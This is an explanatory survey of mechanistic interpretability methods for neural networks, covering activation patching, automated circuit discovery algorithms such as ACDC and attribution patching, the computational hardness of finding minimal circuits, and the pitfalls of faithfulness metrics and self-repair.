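# Explaining parts of neural networks in high-level terms: methods, findings and limits

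## What it means to explain part of a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit its data. Developers therefore know how they trained a network, but usually not how the finished network arrives at an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's weights and internal activity. They usually take a small part at a time and try to state in ordinary terms what it computes, for instance that a few units detect a repeated name in a sentence. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this work into breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing them. When a test fails, either the hypothesis or the division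 into parts needs to change.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each token's position the layers share one running vector, the residual stream. In the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made standard, a layer reads from the stream and then writes to it by adding its own result. If h is the content of the stream on arrival at a layer, the layer computes

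h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attn stands for a set of attention heads that work in parallel. A head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position up to the current one and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

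Heads and blocks only add to the stream, so its content at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier components wrote. A head in a late layer can read what a head wrote many layers earlier. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are components (heads, MLP blocks or neurons), with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. A subnetwork is any selection of these nodes and edges, and a circuit is a subnetwork that someone proposes as responsible for one behaviour. The graph leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read, which Elhage and colleagues mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.

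### Features and superposition

Some neurons come close to standing for a single thing, which makes them easier to explain, but others stand for several. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe families of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each neuron preferring one orientation. They also describe a neuron in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such neurons polysemantic. Connections between polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, an analyst has 25 possible connections to tell apart. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads also serve several purposes.

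For this reason many researchers work with features, which are directions in the network's activity and may involve many neurons. If features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present at strengths x₁ and x₂, the activity is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, and each additional active feature adds another such term. Researchers have not settled what counts as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat plus car. The second, any property a human understands, would leave out properties that a protein-folding network may represent but chemists have not yet discovered. They loosely adopted the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

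The same work proposes an explanation for why neurons end up with several meanings. The researchers trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it introduces errors because the features interfere with each other. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. It registers at about −0.81 on the other two, but a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes that part of the error. Superposition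 is worthwhile when features are rare, because two are seldom active at once. It works even better in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the expected regime as one with far fewer features active at once than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

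It is less certain how much of this applies to large language models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons formed even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Choosing which components to explain therefore involves guessing where the meaningful units are, and a neat result at the level of heads does not show that heads were the right level.

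### Changing a component to see what it does

A language model should continue the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To find the components behind that answer, researchers interfere with them. The bluntest method is ablation, in which they run the model on the prompt, replace one component's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset, and see how the prediction of "Paris" changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the model. But the activation may carry several facts at once (the text is English, it is about a location, the landmark is the Eiffel Tower), and either kind of ablation can erase all of them together.

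Activation patching compares a clean prompt with an altered one that differs only in the fact being studied. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) use a clean prompt about a landmark in Paris and the altered prompt "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome". They run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations, then run it on the altered prompt and record the output. Finally, they run the altered prompt again with one component's activation replaced by the stored clean value. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating this for every component shows which ones matter.

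The altered prompt determines which components such a map can include. If the sentence is translated into Italian, patching identifies components that track the language. If "in the city of" is changed to "in the country of", patching identifies components that select which fact about the landmark to report. Comparing a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with one about the Colosseum will miss a component that detects only that the answer is a place, however much the model relies on it, because that component behaves the same way for both.

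To measure the shift, researchers commonly use the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda scale it as

effect = (LD patched − LD altered) / (LD clean − LD altered),

which gives 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it restores the clean behaviour in full. With invented numbers: if the difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the altered one and 2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure more than probability because components add to the stream, and additions to the stream translate roughly into additions to the logits. The same boost of 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can mislead too. A patch that simply damages the model may lower "Rome" without raising "Paris", so they advise looking at the two logits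 separately as well.

Patching clean activations into the altered run tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer. Researchers can also patch altered activations into the clean run, which tests whether the model needs the component. Patching in only one direction can miss part of a circuit. For example, if the answer depends on A and B together, restoring A alone doesn't recover the answer because B still has the wrong value, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone recovers the answer, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works.

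### Four claims under one word

A researcher who offers an explanation of the Paris answer may be claiming to know where in the network the computation happens, what each part contributes, which algorithm the parts carry out together, or which inputs and models the account applies to. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, drawing on a comparison with neuroscience. Each claim needs different evidence, and establishing one does not establish the next.

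A claim about where a network stores a fact has to be tested by intervening on the network. A small classifier, called a probe, can be trained to read the landmark's city off the activity in some layer, but networks also hold information that they do not use. Hu and colleagues cite language models that encode grammatical properties irrelevant to the task they were trained on. The result of an intervention also depends on how it is done. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of spoiling the clean prompt, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in the model GPT-2 XL. When they added random noise to the landmark's vectors, the effect of patching MLP blocks peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in another landmark, most of the peak vanished; noise gave peaks two to five times as high. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that do not occur in ordinary use, though they do not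 call the noise results illusory. Swapping looks like the safer default, but with either method, a claim that "layer 16 stores the fact" is hard to interpret without knowing the procedure behind it.

Even if the location is right, ablation alone doesn't show what the MLP blocks do there. They might retrieve the city, pass along what another component retrieved, or only strengthen a signal already present, and ablating them would hurt the answer in each case. The size of the damage is also a poor guide, because other components sometimes compensate. In a study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, they made up about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so the ablated component looked less than a third as important as it was. A claim about what a part does must therefore predict which later quantities will change, in which direction, and which will stay the same. The case that Olah and colleagues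 made for their curve neurons is still a good model. They generated images to excite the neurons and got curves. When they rotated natural images, one neuron stopped responding as its neighbour started. They also worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the incoming weights, then set new weights by hand to implement it, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Even so, they allowed that rare inputs of some other kind might also activate the neurons.

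Describing an algorithm requires specifying how the parts depend on one another as well as what each part does. Component A may affect the output through B, or A may act directly while B takes input from A and adjusts the strength of the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result for both arrangements, but path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another, distinguishes them. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between a procedure and its physical parts with a cash register, an example in the tradition of the neuroscientist David Marr. A cash register may add using decimal digits and carrying, or in binary, and engineers can build either procedure from gears or silicon. Knowing which gears turn does not by itself reveal which procedure the machine uses.

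*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a proof that a network can count as implementing any suitable algorithm if the translation between the network's states and the algorithm's steps can be complicated enough. A match between a network and an algorithm therefore means little unless something limits the translation. The paper proposes checking whether the algorithm also predicts behaviour on new versions of the task, as a teacher might use different shapes to test whether a child has grasped a rule about shapes.

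That answer makes the range of an explanation part of its quality, and range needs its own evidence. Patching results directly cover only the prompts used in the test. Extending them requires repeating the tests on paraphrases, related tasks and separately trained models. The results can differ for different claims about the same circuit. Hu and colleagues point to circuits in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the heads carrying it out changed, so claims about the algorithm generalized but claims about its location did not.

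### From image models to the 2022 survey

Researchers have looked inside neural networks since at least the 1980s, but the current study of circuits began with *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect them into circuits, and similar features and circuits recur across models. Their evidence came mainly from one vision model and thousands of hours of inspection. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to transformers, starting with models that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They could explain much of what these small models did, but reported far less success with MLP blocks. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, had 96 layers, each with an MLP block.

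*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 300 works and sorts them by the part of the network they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. It divides the work on subnetworks into sparsity, modularity and circuits. Sparsity methods remove connections until few enough remain to follow. In some cases, almost 99 per cent of the weights can be removed with little loss of performance, but one study found that individual neurons in pruned networks were no easier to interpret. Modularity methods divide the whole network into groups of neurons, either by building it with separate branches or by sorting the neurons of a trained network according to their connections or responses. Circuit analysis studies one subnetwork at a time instead of dividing up the whole network.

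Räuker and colleagues wrote that many of the successes of circuit analysis concerned toy models and took intensive work by experts, and that attempts to partition trained networks into modules had had "very limited success". They also complained that the literature routinely mistook hypotheses for conclusions, and insisted that an interpretation is valid only for the kind of data on which someone has tested it. Their judgment about toy models is dated, because they made it before researchers extracted features from models with billions of parameters. Their complaint about untested hypotheses is less dated, since Barez and colleagues still list selective examples and missing baselines among the field's problems in 2026. Räuker and colleagues thought researchers would have to automate the search for circuits before circuits could be of practical use in improving models, and the first widely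 used algorithm for this search appeared in 2023.

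## Finding the subnetwork

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step workflow that earlier circuit studies had in common. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a metric that measures it. They then choose the units into which to divide the network. Finally, they repeatedly patch activations to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates only this last step. The first two still require judgment, and a poor choice in either can spoil the search.

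### Choosing the behaviour and the prompts

Most circuit studies use narrow tasks, because a vague behaviour probably mixes several mechanisms. A common example is the Greater-Than task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the small language model GPT-2 small should continue with a two-digit number above 41. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) measures performance as the total probability of the numbers from 42 to 99 minus the total for 00 to 41. Its altered prompts change the starting year to one ending in 01, which makes nearly all low numbers valid answers too.

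Two studies of the same task can use different altered prompts. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave some milk to" and should answer "Mary". Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which makes Mary and John about equally likely answers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) swaps the roles of the two people, so the right answer becomes "John". One name still occurs twice, so a search using this swap would miss a component that detects only that a name is repeated.

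Conmy and colleagues showed that the results can depend heavily on what replaces the removed activations. They ran ACDC on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known algorithms, so the right circuits were known in advance. ACDC recovered the circuits poorly when it replaced activations with values from altered inputs, but recovered both perfectly at any setting when it used zeros. The results also depend on the measure used. On IOI, searches designed to preserve the logit difference missed the heads that push against the right answer, since removing those heads only improves the score.

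### Heads, neurons or learned features

Searching over attention heads and whole MLP blocks takes the least computation because there are few of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Each had between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, compared with roughly 230,000 to 350,000 MLP neurons. Heads and blocks also give stable results across prompts. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then defined the task circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of those circuits. With a gradient-based search, the task circuit covered a median of 89 per cent of each prompt's own circuit.

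Much the same heads and blocks turned up for every task, and ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With neurons as the units, ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, but the task circuit covered only about 4 per cent of each prompt's circuit. Researchers looking for what is specific to one task therefore have reason to study units smaller than heads and blocks, though the task circuits they find will probably cover less of each prompt's circuit.

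Superposition gives a reason to doubt neurons as well, and many researchers use features learned by a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of many features of which only a few are active at once. It computes the strengths of the features as

f = g(W(x − b) + c),

where x is the activity, W, b and c are learned numbers, and g is a nonlinear function that sets most of the results to zero. Circuits made of these features can be very small. For subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The parents") in the model Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 100 features to account for most of the model's performance, but about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Features have drawbacks, though. Someone has to train the autoencoder, and it never reproduces the activity exactly. When the researchers deleted the part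 of the residual stream that the features failed to reproduce, performance collapsed. Some of the behaviour evidently runs through activity that has no feature to label it.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the comparison had been unfair to neurons because earlier work treated an MLP block's outputs as its neurons. By that point, the block's second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before that matrix, where the nonlinear function has acted on each neuron separately. They tested both on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, ranking the units on 300 pairs of prompts and checking the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. A circuit of activations could be about 100 times smaller than a circuit of outputs while preserving the same share of the behaviour.

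Ranking the neurons with a better method, relevance patching, closed the remaining gap with learned features. When the researchers then set all but about 200 neurons to their averages, the model kept nearly all of the behaviour, and ablating just those 200 removed nearly all of it. They left the attention heads intact throughout, so the result covers only the MLP blocks' part of the task. It also may not apply to older models such as Pythia. Llama's MLP blocks multiply two sets of activations together, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this newer design lets a block hold more features while keeping few neurons active. They found similar results in two Gemma 2 models.

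The researchers also tried a two-step question, asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, turning the activations up or down changed the model's answer in line with the group's label. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. These are strong results for units that need no extra training, but the circuits are still hard to read. In the grammar task, preserving 80 per cent of the behaviour took about 100,000 connections between neurons, and for the Dallas question the researchers had first excluded 12 neurons by hand.

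### Dividing the whole network into modules

Researchers can also sort all of a network's neurons into modules and then ask what each module does, rather than starting from one behaviour. The survey by Räuker and colleagues describes two ways of doing this. The first treats the network as a graph, with the weights as connection strengths, and looks for groups of neurons that are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest. It uses only the weights, so it requires no data. The second groups neurons that respond to the same inputs or are associated with the same outputs. One project in the survey added statistical tests that estimate how interpretable each group is without a person inspecting it.

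This work produced few readable modules, as the survey's verdict of very limited success suggests. One likely reason is that a partition puts every neuron in exactly one group, which does not suit neurons and heads that serve several purposes. Li and Subramani's results support this explanation. On average, the circuits they found for two different tasks had 56 per cent of their combined heads and blocks in common, and most of the shared units were MLP blocks. Any division into separate modules would have to assign each of those blocks to one task or the other, or put them in a general module with an uninformative label. Räuker and colleagues suggested combining clustering with training methods that encourage modules to form.

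Learned masks avoid the problem because a weight can belong to more than one mask. For example, to find the weights responsible for recognising dogs, a researcher freezes an image classifier and trains a mask that switches off as many weights as possible while preserving the classifier's accuracy on dogs. The weights left on are the subnetwork for dogs. The researcher can then train a second mask for cats and see how much the two subnetworks overlap.

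A mask can also cover heads and blocks. Subnetwork probing trains such a mask by learning a value between 0 and 1 for each component. The objective rewards both accuracy and switching components off. After training, the method rounds each value to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to search for circuits and found it competitive with ACDC. But it also partly succeeded in finding "circuits" in control networks that had been reset and no longer had the relevant skill. An optimiser with enough freedom can assemble a subnetwork that performs a task even if the original network never used it that way, so finding one is weak evidence about how the original network performs the task.

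### Testing connections one at a time

Path patching can test a single connection, from a sender h (an attention head) to a receiver r. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) applied it to the IOI task in three steps:

1. Run the model on the original and altered prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with h set to its altered value and all other heads frozen at their original values. Store the value that r would now take.
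3. Run the original prompt once more with r set to that stored value, let everything after r respond, and see how much the logit difference changes.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route from h to r that passes through them. The MLP blocks are not frozen, so a route through an MLP block still counts as direct. If r is the final state of the residual stream, the result is the direct effect of h on the answer. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalised the technique to any number of paths.

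The results of the first step can be reused, so testing each pair of components takes two more runs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and testing them all would take about 19,000 runs. In practice, researchers start at the output, find the heads that affect it directly, then test only the components that feed into those heads, and keep working backwards.

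ACDC follows the same backward order but leaves no choices to the researcher along the way. It begins with the full graph of the model, G, and a working copy, H. Starting from the output, it visits each node and tries to cut each incoming edge by replacing what flows along it with the value from the altered prompt. To measure the damage it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that equals 0 when they are identical. It deletes the edge for good if

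D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. ACDC then moves on to the next edge, and whatever remains at the end is the circuit.

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had previously found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. The published algorithm tests each edge once, using one run over the prompts, so it needs about 32,000 runs. The number of edges, and so the number of runs, grows at most with the square of the number of nodes, which is a lot of computation for a large model. A later paper mistakenly describes this growth as exponential.

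ACDC never revisits a decision, so the order of its tests can matter, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their tasks. When either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the resulting circuit doesn't show that the model has a backup.

### Estimating every connection at once

A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes when an activation changes slightly. Training already relies on an efficient way to compute gradients, the backward pass, which works back from the output and yields the gradient for every activation in the network at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, uses this to estimate what patching each edge would do. For an edge from u to v,

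estimated effect = (z′ − z) · ∇L,

where z is u's output on the clean prompt, z′ is its output on the altered prompt, and ∇L is the gradient of the chosen measure with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest effects, whether positive or negative. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand. EAP recovered the circuits better on two tasks, and a version of ACDC did better on the third. However, EAP's estimates of the effects of patching were surprisingly poor. On one task, they explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. EAP can evidently find many of the right edges while misjudging the sizes of their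 effects. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the network and then running ACDC on what remains, which gave better results than EAP alone.

The estimate can fail completely. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), which rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. Let a be 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching in the altered value changes the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so EAP multiplies the change in a, which is −3, by 0 and predicts no effect. Using the gradient at the altered point would be no better, since it is 1 there and the prediction would be −3.

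Integrated gradients, a technique borrowed from work on which input words matter to a model, solves this by averaging the gradient along the way from one value to the other. Between 0 and 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying by −3 gives −1, the right answer. Hanna and colleagues combined this with EAP to make EAP-IG:

estimated effect = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, m.

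Here x and x′ are the token vectors of the clean and altered prompts. The method runs the model on m blends of the two and averages the gradients. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which takes about five times as much compute as EAP. Five steps give a rough approximation. In the example, they would fall at a = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and only the first has a gradient of 1, so the estimate would be −0.6. A real network introduces a further error, because blending the prompts changes all the activations together and an individual activation may not move in a straight line.

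The averaging helped most where EAP had failed. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits preserved none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low. Nearly everything else depends on that edge, and EAP-IG found it. On IOI, however, the circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60 per cent of the model's performance when scored by the logit difference, while circuits chosen by actually patching each edge quickly passed 80 per cent.

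Relevance patching, or RelP, gets a similar benefit from a single backward pass. It keeps EAP's formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

estimated effect = (z′ − z) · ρ.

To compute ρ, it treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on the original prompt. For instance, it holds the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation fixed. In the example, min(a, 1) at a = 3 becomes a times 1/3, so the coefficient is 1/3 and the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. The rule would fail if the altered value were 2 instead of 0. The output is 1 at both points, so the true effect would be 0, as the plain gradient predicts, but this rule would predict −1/3.

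Real networks seem to resemble the first case more often. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching, which applies the same gradient estimate to whole components. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. RelP requires choosing suitable rules for each type of layer, so a new architecture may need new rules. RelP and EAP-IG often return quite different circuits for the same task.

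Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tried to predict which gradient estimates will be wrong. If δ is the change in an activation, then

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder,

where H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. They found that this curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was almost unrelated to it, with a correlation of 0.04, and using it to correct the estimates made them worse. Their remedy is to compute the term ½ δᵀHδ for each component, divide its size by the size of the estimate, and distrust the estimate if the ratio is near 1 or above. They then add the term to the estimates that look unreliable. This costs about three times as much as a single backward pass, and a version that repeats the correction at five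 points along the path cut the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task at that size. A single correction cannot rescue the example above, because at a = 3 the curvature is 0 as well as the gradient. For the components that matter most to an explanation, patching them directly is still the safest check.

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges, rewarding it for preserving the behaviour. The trained agent found circuits for twelve behaviours it had practised on and for others it had not seen, without a new search for each.

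### Why the smallest circuit is out of reach

The underlying problem is the number of possible circuits, which remains even when each run takes less computation. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets, and the effect of removing one neuron can depend on which others are already gone. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any method could avoid searching through these subsets. A basic version of the problem is to find, for a given network M, input x and number u, a circuit C with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or to report that none exists.

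They proved that this problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. The problem remains hard when the search is restricted to shallow networks, or when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest, under any of the five definitions of "close" or "usually right" that they considered. They obtained similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output, and for finding a small set to patch. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. For a single input, researchers can translate the problem into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that has good practical solvers. Computer scientists do not expect an efficient translation of that kind to exist for the version that covers all inputs.

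An easier goal is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. A search can find one by removing neurons in any order until the output changes, then restoring the last one removed. That neuron is essential to the resulting circuit, but the others may not be. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC succeeds because it is well suited to finding circuits of this kind. It makes one pass through the network, so an edge that mattered when ACDC tested it may be unnecessary by the end.

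These proofs concern the hardest cases in multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), with neurons as the units. Trained networks could have regular structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it. The results are also relevant to neuron-level searches in transformers, which contain MLP blocks. Searching can still be worthwhile, since a circuit can be useful without being the smallest. But the output of ACDC or EAP-IG does not justify calling it "the" circuit for a behaviour, or concluding that the components left out play no part in it.

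## Checking that the subnetwork accounts for the behaviour

To check a proposed circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This share is the circuit's faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the usual formula:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

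Here m is a measure of performance, usually the average logit difference over a set of prompts. The intact model gives m(full), the model with everything outside the circuit ablated gives m(circuit), and the model with every component ablated gives m(empty). Subtracting m(empty) removes any preference for the right answer that the model would have even without the circuit.

A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on average, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for instance because it leaves out heads that make that answer less likely. It falls below 0 if the circuit does worse than an empty one. If the aim is to explain the model, a score of 1.3 is as much of a mismatch as 0.7.

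The choice of ablation can greatly change a circuit's score. In an invented example, the full model's logit difference is 4.0. With one kind of ablation, m(empty) is −0.5 and m(circuit) is 3.4, so the circuit scores 3.9/4.5, or 0.87. With another kind, m(empty) is 1.0 and m(circuit) is 1.9, so the same circuit scores 0.9/3.0, or 0.30. Some studies skip the subtraction and divide m(circuit) by m(full), which would give 0.85 and 0.48.

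Even a perfect score can hide a missing backup, such as a head B that produces the answer only when head A fails. A circuit that contains A alone is fully faithful, but if researchers remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model carries on using B. Completeness is the requirement that the two respond alike to such removals. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure the shortfall for a removed set S as

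incompleteness = |[m(full) − m(full without S)] − [m(circuit) − m(circuit without S)]|.

A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing it doesn't need. Removing components one at a time is a poor test, because a head and its backup would each look unnecessary. *Interpretability in the Wild*, the original study of the IOI circuit, therefore counted a head as needed if removing it mattered once some other heads were gone. There are too many subsets to try them all, so researchers test completeness and minimality on only a few.

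### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The invented example has real counterparts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such test:

- the size of the units
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions to ablate
- whether to damage a clean run or repair an altered one
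- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

The IOI circuit originally scored 87 per cent on a test that replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages and took account of the token positions at which each head was supposed to matter. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable choices gave scores above 100 per cent or below 0. Scores fell when they used values from altered prompts instead of averages, or ablated at every token position, and rose when they ablated edges instead of heads. The circuit's discoverers had described it as a set of edges at particular positions, but the test that best fitted this description gave a median score well over 100 per cent.

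In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. They used ACDC to find circuits for copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Because testing only the selected edges gave lower scores here but higher scores for IOI, no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

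Averages also hide a lot of variation between prompts. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after computing the percentage. Take two invented prompts on which the full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85 per cent. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75 and 500, which average 288.

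Some of the disagreement arises because different ablations require the circuit to do different tasks. Miller and colleagues used this to explain why ACDC had seemed to fail on compiled models when it replaced activations with values from altered inputs. In one of those models, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing them with values from another input changes nothing, and the circuit does not need the edge. Replacing them with zeros erases the positions, so the edge becomes essential. Conmy and colleagues had searched with altered inputs but compared the results with the circuit required under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used altered inputs for both the search and the reference circuits, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

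The choice of replacement values also matters for the IOI circuit. Averages over similar sentences keep the information that a name should come next, so replacing activations with them tests only the choice between the names. Replacing activations with zeros erases that information too.

### Self-repair

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is enough. To test whether the model needs the circuit, researchers ablate the circuit and leave everything else running. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, score the damage as

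necessity = (m(full) − m(full without circuit)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

This test can give badly misleading results when later components compensate for the ablated ones, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues described this in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect.

Ablating a component can make it seem unimportant when other components compensate for its loss. In the IOI circuit, three attention heads, called name movers, are largely responsible for writing the right name to the output. When Gong and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of about 11 per cent. Eight backup heads had nearly tripled their direct contribution to the answer, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

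Tests on the intact model can also miss the backups. Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by any measure taken on one component at a time in the intact model, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and measure how much its effect increases. Ranking heads by this increase separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.67.

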